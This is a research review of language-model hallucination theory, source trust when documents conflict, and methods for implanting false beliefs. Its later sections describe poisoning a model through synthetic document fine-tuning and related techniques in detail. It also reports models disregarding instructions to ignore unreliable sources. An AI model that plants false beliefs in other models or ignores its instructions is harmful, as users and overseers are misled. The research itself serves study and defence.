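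The errors counted in the argument are therefore about people the model has never read about, so the argument would apply even to a model that remembered every birthday in its training text after seeing it once. Real models usually need to see a fact far more often, so they should also get many of the 200 obituary birthdays wrong.

The 20 per cent must also be a share of statements, not of people. If a corpus mentions 200 people's birthdays once each and 800 celebrities' birthdays 1,000 times each, 20 per cent of the people appear once but account for only 0.02 per cent of the statements. The argument then predicts hardly any errors, because it assumes that users ask about each birthday as often as the corpus mentions it. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will see many more errors.

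In the earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, not counting answers of "I don't know". |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text.

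With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be raised much.

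Miao and Kearns tested the prediction with simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) and found that false statements increased roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements, as the δ term would allow.

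### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. This makes the result stronger, since errors in real text would normally add to the model's mistakes. The proof also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect that allowing more ways would lead to more mistakes.

A more restrictive assumption is that each answer is random and cannot be inferred from the others. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of most knowledge. A model can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, and it can often infer a person's native language from where they live. The singleton rate is of little use for facts like these.

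A model could avoid the false statements by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues agree, and describe the statements as inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. A base model gives a date because the text it imitates usually gives one. Later training can teach it to decline to answer, but makes it less well calibrated. Developers have been slow to reward declining because most tests give no credit for it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini even though it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly, far more than GPT-5-mini did.

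Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the cause. They study an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Vempala, and show that a simpler property, which they call innovation, is enough. A model is innovative if it gives some probability to statements that are not in its training data. Under their assumptions, such a model will almost certainly produce falsehoods, calibrated or not, and more data alone won't prevent it. A model that only repeats its training text avoids the problem but is of little use.

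The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out learning from patterns. The framework also has no independent notion of truth. If a model trains on Wikipedia, anything that might appear there counts as a fact, including mistakes, and everything else counts as a hallucination. This is a reasonable way to study missing data, but it can't be used to compare the harm from missing data with the harm from false data.

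### What removing errors cannot repair

Suppose users ask a base model for the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people. The training text never mentions 200 of these birthdays and mentions another 30 only once each, incorrectly. If the model remembers everything it has read and guesses the rest, it will get about 230 wrong. Deleting the 30 false statements would barely change this total, because the model would have to guess those birthdays too. Correcting them would reduce the total to about 200. Reducing it further would require giving the model new information or getting it to answer "I don't know."

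Deletion can even make things worse if a filter removes whole pages. A page with one wrong date may contain the only account of a person's career, and deleting it can leave the model with too few exposures to learn the correct facts.

A larger corpus may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five common collections of training text and found that they covered much the same subjects, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The group expected even five times as much data to bring only small gains on rare facts. Giving models documents to use when answering was more promising, although models still did somewhat better on subjects common in their training text.

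Developers can also increase exposures by having a language model rewrite scarce material. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography, and models trained on them stored nearly as much information per parameter as those trained on the original sentences. But Llama 2 sometimes added details that weren't in the originals. Rewriting also repeats any error in the original page across the new versions.

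## Which source a model follows when documents disagree

Suppose a corpus gives two opening years for a bridge, each on the same number of pages. A model may still favour one year, even though neither appears more often. Experiments suggest that what it learns also depends, though usually only modestly, on who published the pages, how carefully their authors wrote them, and how well the same sites agree with the rest of the corpus on other subjects.

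### Sources that were right before

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has already proved useful. They gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote short definitions linking each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings of characters that stood for a reliable source and an unreliable one.

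In the first stage, they fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on these definitions, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so one might say that abc was Socrates while the answers said that abc had lived in the UK.

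The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with nothing to show which were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised both but made more use of those with the reliable tag.

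Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They found a possible mechanism in the gradients. When a definition had the reliable tag, the parameter changes that made it more likely were more similar to those that made the matching answers more likely, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. They don't know what causes this similarity.

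They also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was accurate. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition matched the answers in the training text. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95 per cent of the time, the tags mattered more than the answers. The model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though answers in the training text contradicted the false ones.

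When the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which is harder to explain. The result reversed when they combined the two stages into one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a similar finding by Berglund and colleagues about sources, and suggests that models infer a source's reliability because this explains the rest of their training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy data, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a real corpus.

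### Why formal text has an advantage

Real pages are rarely labelled for reliability, but their style can serve as a cue to it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave a different set. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both sets and measured how often it gave a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact. A model with no preference would do so 50 per cent of the time.

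| Styles in conflict | Facts on which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The model still followed the newspaper version when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences, and in another family of models the preference for newspapers was stronger in larger models.

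Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a style when texts in that style tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that disagreed about every person they described. For some people, they added pages with no named source, nine supporting the first group for every one supporting the second. For the others, the only evidence was the newspapers' conflicting claims. The model came to favour the first group's claims about these other people too. When the extra pages supported both groups equally, it favoured neither.

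The same method could remove the preference for formal text. The preference disappeared when other pages supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine to one. It therefore probably comes from newspapers and scientific reports agreeing with other pages more often than novels do, rather than from formality itself. However, Li and colleagues tested this only in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

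A source's agreement with other pages is a good guide to its reliability if most of those pages are right. But if most pages about a subject repeat a myth, a source that repeats it will appear more reliable than one that corrects it. The model could then favour the first source on other subjects too.

### Groups of truthful authors

A model may also treat an unfamiliar source like the sources it resembles. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that learns to recognise such a group, which they call a persona, could continue a text as a typical member would.

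Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10 per cent. The questions cover unrelated facts, so the model couldn't have learned the test answers from the training ones. Training on ordinary trivia didn't make the model more truthful.

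However, the model may partly have learned to deny things, because so many of TruthfulQA's true answers are denials. Joshi and colleagues also tested it on 83 questions about other misconceptions. Training on true answers raised the score on these only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. The evidence that training affects answers on other subjects is therefore stronger for false answers than for true ones.

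To see where such groups come from, Joshi and colleagues trained a tiny model on equations by invented authors. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, some authors usually used the true meaning of every symbol, and others usually used the false one. When an author who had been truthful about three symbols used a fourth for the first time, the model predicted the true meaning.

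In the other version, the three main authors were each truthful about only two of the four symbols, with little overlap. The model predicted that the same truthful newcomer would give the false meaning of the fourth symbol, because the main author most like the newcomer was wrong about that symbol. The true meaning of every symbol appeared in both versions, but truthful authors formed a recognisable group only in the first.

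The model had also learned the false answers. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations, whichever author it was imitating. Fine-tuning for truthfulness may therefore work largely by changing which answer a model gives, rather than by teaching it a new one.

### Web addresses and the order of training

Developers can make sources easier to recognise by labelling them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten benchmarks as a standard model trained on 240 billion. Random strings worked as well as the real names, as long as every page from the same site had the same string. The benefit evidently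 came from grouping pages by site and didn't depend on what the names meant.

The labels also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it answered 60.9 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. These experiments, like the earlier ones showing that tags help a model store facts, measured general performance, so they don't show which page a model would follow if two labelled pages disagreed.

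*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) confirmed that labelling pages with their web addresses speeds up training. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. But the paper found no benefit from labelling pages by topic or educational quality, whereas Gao and colleagues had found topic labels almost as useful as addresses. This may be because Gao's topic labels were more specific, such as "technology leader biography". The result for quality labels suggests that marking the better pages isn't enough on its own.

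Training with labels can also make a model worse at handling unlabelled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with labels do better on long prompts but worse on short ones, which give little evidence about the kind of text. On unlabelled tests, Gao and colleagues' model averaged 50.3 per cent when trained with addresses throughout and 56.7 per cent when the final stage left them out, compared with 55.7 per cent for a standard model.

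The position of a source's name in a document also matters, because a name at the end comes too late to affect how the model predicts the text. When Li and colleagues moved the newspapers' names from the beginning of each biography to the end, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups.

It is less clear whether a model favours the document it trained on most recently. Slocum and colleagues cite a paper reporting that models' activations encode how recently they trained on something. Models could use this information to favour newer claims, but this finding doesn't show that they do. In the experiment with aliases, reliable tags helped just as much when the researchers mixed the two stages.

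### Writers who stick to what they know

A vote among equal sources can't remove a misconception that most of them share. Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, which they call skill selection. It works if people write more about subjects they understand, so that experts supply most of the text on each subject.

Their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition for two experts, a and b, and a model that reproduces the mixture of their answers. The model can be more accurate than both only if

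E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how often expert a answers question x correctly, g(a | x) is the share of the text about x that expert a wrote, and E is the average over the test questions. For the condition to hold, the expert who is better at a question must, on average, also write more about it.

In an invented example, half the questions are about baking and half about cars. A baker is right about baking 90 per cent of the time and about cars 30 per cent of the time. A mechanic has the opposite record, so each is right 60 per cent of the time overall. If they write equally about both subjects, the expression is zero and the model also scores 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, it is

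½ · (0.9 − 0.3)(0.8 − 0.2) + ½ · (0.3 − 0.9)(0.2 − 0.8) = 0.36

and the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on the other's subject, the expression is −0.36 and accuracy falls to 42 per cent.

A model can meet the condition and still do worse than the better expert alone. If one expert is right 90 per cent of the time on everything, the other is right 50 per cent of the time, and the better one writes 80 per cent of the text, the expression is positive at 0.24, but the model scores only 82 per cent.

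Skill selection can overcome even a myth that almost everybody believes. Suppose ten writers each know the truth about a different one of ten subjects and repeat the same myth about each of the others. If each writes one page on every subject, every subject has nine false pages and one true one, and greedy decoding always gives the myth. If each writes 20 pages on the subject they know and one on each of the others, every subject has 20 true pages and nine false ones, so greedy decoding is right about all ten subjects even though each writer is right about only one.

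Abreu and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-2 on text from simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own areas, the model's accuracy was almost perfect, and it improved as the experts kept to those areas more strictly. Each expert's errors seem to have been random, as in the experiment on voting, so some of this success may have come from errors cancelling out. The experiment may therefore not have tested shared misconceptions, which the theory also covers.

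The condition can also fail in practice. People who believe a conspiracy theory may write about it far more than historians do.

### Documents in the prompt

When a search tool puts documents into a model's prompt, the model can compare them and reason about them before answering, which should make it easier to reject a bad source than it is during training. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models reject bad sources in this setting. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources, and labelled each document with its supposed source. They also told the tested models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

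The test has three tasks. In one, the only relevant document is unreliable, and the model should say that it doesn't know the answer. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. In the last, the model writes a summary and should leave out anything that only the unreliable source mentions. These are the failure rates when the unreliable source was a rambling, conspiratorial document of unknown origin and the reliable one, if present, imitated the Encyclopaedia Britannica:

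| Model | Only the unreliable document | Conflicting figures | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |

The models could usually identify the better source, and those that reason before answering chose well between conflicting figures. They often did not apply this judgement in the other tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, then included a grant programme from it in the summary. The first task is demanding, since a user might prefer a doubtful answer with a warning to no answer, but the models had clear instructions and o3 never followed them.

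These models are more than a year old, but later work has found similar problems. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that a source's popularity affected their answers more than its reliability did, though both effects were small. Changing the prompt helped somewhat. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits that paper with distinguishing between misjudging a source and failing to use a correct judgement. Gemini clearly made the second mistake with the fan fiction.

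Repetition can also override a model's preference for certain sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. Most models favoured tables from government agencies, then those from newspapers, and then those from individuals and social media users. But when the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's. Repetition had a similar effect when two different users each had a separate copy of the table, but listing both users on one table had little effect. The repeated text evidently influenced the models more than the number of people who agreed.

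Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Combining fine-tuning with prompting reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent in one small model. Schuster and colleagues made the models answer immediately, and models that reason first might do better.

### When a false source looks reputable

These cues work only when unreliable sources are recognisable. Anyone can write a false page in the style of a newspaper, with correct spelling. A site can also be right about almost everything and wrong about one thing, and the experiment with the 95 per cent reliable tag suggests that its good record would make a model more likely to accept the false claim. If no other page covers the subject, there is nothing to compare the claim with.

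Even a visible flaw in a source may not stop a model from following it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one example, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49 per cent, while the others put it at about 82 per cent. The analyst described a sensible method but gave a 95 per cent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible with a sample of 2,400 customers. It should have been about 4 points wide.

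Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In this example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, but still planned to answer 52 to 55 per cent, which gives an influence of 0.8 to 0.9. Across the experiments, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. Jargon from the wrong field added almost none, so the models weren't impressed by everything that sounded technical.

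When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the retention claim alone and asked them to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95 per cent of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was readable questioned the interval only 12 to 29 per cent of the time, and often accepted the analyst's figure anyway.

Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings in the prompt make models more sceptical of both good and bad statistics. This was true of Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.5 was more selective. When it was asked to check whether the numbers were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63.

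A model that rejects more false documents may also reject true ones, so it isn't necessarily better at judging sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes testing models with both genuine and plausible but false updates on the same question, and counting how often they change their answer when they shouldn't.

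## How false claims become firm beliefs

A false document in a prompt affects one conversation, but training on it changes the model itself, and can do so even when the model has already learned the correct fact. How firmly the model believes the false claim depends on how many documents repeat it, how consistent those documents are, and how much of the model's other knowledge contradicts it.

### Retraining a model on facts it already knows

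Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on new text about 52 well-known facts. They paired each fact with a believable false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 1922 as the end of the First World War. The false version appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the text, and the true version appeared in the rest.

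| False share of the text | Answers that matched the false version | Average log-likelihood difference (3-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The last column compares only the first token of each answer. A value of −7.3 means that the false answer's first token is about 1,500 times as likely as the true answer's. At 50 per cent, the average is negative even though at most a third of the answers were false, probably because a few questions had shifted so strongly towards the false answer that they pulled the average down.

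At most levels, 25 to 35 per cent of the answers matched neither version. Churina and colleagues conclude that the false claims replaced the true ones instead of making the models less certain. However, some of the answers that matched neither version came from models that had stopped following formatting instructions, so the number of such answers is a poor measure of uncertainty.

Excluding unclear answers, the models gave the false version about 7 to 14 per cent of the time when it made up 10 per cent of the text, and about 36 to 51 per cent of the time when it made up half. These rates are close to what the proportional assumption predicts. They also mean that what the models had learned in pretraining did surprisingly little to stop them from adopting the false version.

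A model's preference on an individual fact changed less smoothly than the averages suggest. It usually stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then switched quickly. When all the text was false, a clear shift came after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but the batch size in its appendix implies about a million. Each step used four short texts, so by then the model had been trained on fewer than 80 texts about each fact. Some of the abruptness may come from the method, because the test records only which answer the model prefers and most saved checkpoints were a tenth of the training run apart.

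Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the change happens. This technique applies the model's last step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. In a 36-layer model that had learned to call the tiger the fastest animal, "cheetah" still scored higher than "tiger" at layer 24. The order reversed at about layer 28, and by the last layer "cheetah" scored 11.5 lower.

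Only the late reversal appeared consistently. The middle layers behaved differently from question to question and averaged close to zero, so the cheetah example isn't typical and doesn't establish that the model retains the fact and overrides it in the late layers. Copying late-layer activations from an unpoisoned model into the retrained one restored the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This helps to locate the change but doesn't show that the retrained model had kept the fact, since the copied activations came from a model that still preferred the right answer.

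The retrained models could also give reasons for their new answers. After 300 training steps, one wrote that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons, when it actually has two. This is weak evidence of belief, because the prompt already contained the false answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained but the explanations no longer made sense. When asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France, one model wrote about planning a long weekend there.

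Training on false text lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, far more than similar training on true text did. Scores on TruthfulQA hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were unclear answers instead of the false claim.

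### Forty thousand documents about one false claim

Slocum and colleagues studied whether a model can absorb a false claim as deeply as real knowledge. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. The description includes evidence for the claim and consequences of it, so that the claim fits with other things the model knows. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposes, writes and revises documents of each kind.

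This produces 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens, for about $80. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They put a tag in front of each synthetic document but did not train the model to produce the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

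They did this separately for 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history contradicts it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some reports of the event contradict it |
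| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data contradicts it |

The cutoff is the date when the model's original training data ends. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried putting each claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. They also tried editing the model's parameters directly with a method called AlphaEdit.

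### How well the claims held up

After synthetic document fine-tuning, the models used most of the claims in related tasks, though they used the egregious ones less often. One model had been taught the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it built the supposed effect into the code and cited the invented research behind it. Another used the false law of gravity when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although all the documents were in English, the models repeated the claims equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The much smaller models in Churina's study transferred their errors to Russian less consistently.

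Prompting also did well on these tasks, but direct editing did not. It often changed one statement without changing the others that should follow from it.

The models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up under scrutiny. The fine-tuned models mostly kept it, even when told that their recent training had included something false and told to reason from first principles. They also usually failed to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim. In debates with Claude Sonnet 4, they often cited details from the invented world to try to persuade it.

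The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. It switched between the true and false claims in at most 10 per cent of its answers. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on plausible ones.

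An ordinary truthfulness probe classified most of the implanted claims, except the most egregious, as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it gave much the same result for claims that appeared only in a prompt, which the models readily abandoned, so a claim can pass this test without being firmly believed.

The researchers therefore tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. Because some of the implanted statements were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising recent training. It still identified most of the false claims, missing only those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The probe may partly have been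 detecting style, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The models might also have been playing a role instead of changing what they believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this doubt about implanted beliefs in general. Slocum and colleagues tested this possibility by telling an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well when asked direct questions, but poorly when also told to examine its reasoning. The fine-tuned models did not show the same drop, so simple pretence seems unlikely to explain their answers about the more plausible claims.

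A model can also learn a claim without using it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe this as one of the biggest obstacles in their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models recalled implanted facts when asked directly, but often reasoned and acted in other tasks as if they had never learned them. Writing documents closer to the task helped. In their hypothetical example, a test asks the model to revise TypeScript code. General documents about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not affect its answer, so they suggest writing about what regulators require when programmers revise TypeScript.

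These results make it hard to answer yes or no when asked whether a model believes a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some earlier work on the method, argues that models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. The physics example fits this description well.

### Why plausible claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues tried to predict which claims would succeed by testing the model before it was trained on them. Its ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were poor predictors. The probability it gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a better predictor, explaining about 60 per cent of the variation on most of their tests.

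Plausible false claims are easier to instil partly because training has to shift the model's probabilities less. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 20 per cent against a true one, training has to shift the log-likelihood difference by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, to make the two equally likely. If the false answer starts at 0.1 per cent, the required shift is about 6.9. A few plausible claims need very little shift. For the events after the cutoff, the researchers had chosen surprising news, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and reversed it. The original model already gave many of the false versions a high probability, so some of the success in this group isn't due to the training.

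The starting probability doesn't explain why a model would use the inverse cube law in one task and reject it in another. A likely reason is that a lot of other knowledge depends on basic facts. What the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites fits the inverse square law, and 40,000 documents can't change all of it. When the model looks for an error, it therefore finds plenty of evidence against the inverse cube law. Very little else depends on whether a particular golfer changed tours, so the model finds no evidence against that claim. This explanation fits the results, but nobody in these experiments tested it by varying the number of related facts while keeping the starting probability the same.

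### What the documents need

The number of documents matters most for implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and models typically began to adopt a claim between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000, the models usually repeated the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff when asked directly. Adding more documents beyond that still made the models more likely to repeat the egregious claims.

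These thresholds are much higher than the roughly 80 texts per fact in Churina's study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. Churina and colleagues trained smaller models, included no unrelated text, and mostly tested for a short answer that the training text had repeated many times. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories in a much larger model.

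Repeating documents can partly make up for having fewer of them. With the same total amount of training, using far fewer different documents did not weaken the model's belief in the plausible claims. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80 to 50 per cent.

The variety of training documents mainly affects how widely a model applies a claim. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. A model trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents. But it was much less likely to use the claim in indirect reasoning, which a developer who asked only direct questions would not notice.

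The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the invented world, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly made the model believe it much more firmly. Making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, believable invented ones or none at all had no clear effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

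This need not conflict with the experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources. In those experiments, the sources disagreed and the training data showed which ones tended to be right. Here every document about the subject made the same claim, so a model had no conflicting claims to choose between and no new evidence about which institutions to trust.

Even explicit warnings often failed to prevent false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the original model identified the documents as untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed its answers.

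One kind of instruction did prevent learning. The researchers turned the documents into conversations, and at the start of each they told the model that the claim was false but that it must pretend otherwise. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false claim. The same instruction was only partly effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that the conversations trained the model to play a character without changing its usual answers. If so, labelling misinformation as false may not be enough to make it harmless as training data, because the model can learn what a document says even if it would judge the document to be false.

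In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false claims as firmly as smaller ones, or more so. Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning, before using that method on it, didn't protect it from adopting false claims.

### Claims supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning instills deeper belief than prompting, but it is slower because every set of claims needs a new training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, placing each claim in a special tag before the documents about it. They then put an unseen claim in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as knowledge.

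The results depend on what counts as belief. An answer that uses a claim but mentions that it comes from the prompt shows only that the model can follow instructions, so Sutradhar and Roger define the "belief rate" as the share of answers that use the claim without mentioning the prompt. Their headline figures, however, include answers that mention it. By that looser measure, the rate on simple questions rose from 9 per cent for the original Qwen3-8B to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000, or about ten points for every tenfold increase in the number of claims. By the stricter measure, it was about 54 per cent with 100 claims and 76 per cent with 4,000.

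Every claim in that comparison had 100 documents, so training a model on more claims also meant training it on more text. A separate test varied the number of documents for each of 40 claims.

| Documents per claim | Used a new claim | Used it without mentioning the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

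Going from 100 to 500 documents per claim added little, which suggests that the gains in the first test came mainly from the variety of claims rather than the extra text. The original model scored 9 per cent in one test and 30 per cent in the other, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The gap between the measures was far wider in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, which had mostly learned to follow the tag. It used new claims about 90 per cent of the time, but it used them without mentioning the prompt no more than 20 per cent of the time.

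Prompting also worked poorly for claims about events after the training cutoff, although these had been among the easiest to implant by training on documents. The model had no knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. A lack of contrary knowledge therefore makes a claim easier to learn in training, but can make it stand out as new information in a prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also challenged the model twice after it had agreed with a claim. The original model still held the false claim at the end of 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the trained model. Models trained on a single claim stuck to it more often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded using the claim without citing the prompt raised the trained model's rate from 47 to 55 per cent, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model only to stop mentioning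 the prompt.

To look for hidden doubt, the researchers translated the activations in the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the ten most prominent. Just after a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words per position and the trained model 0.01, about the same as after a true claim. But training also lowered the count for false statements that appeared in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. The low count after tagged claims may therefore be partly because the model became worse at recognizing falsehood in general.

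### How much this resembles errors on the web

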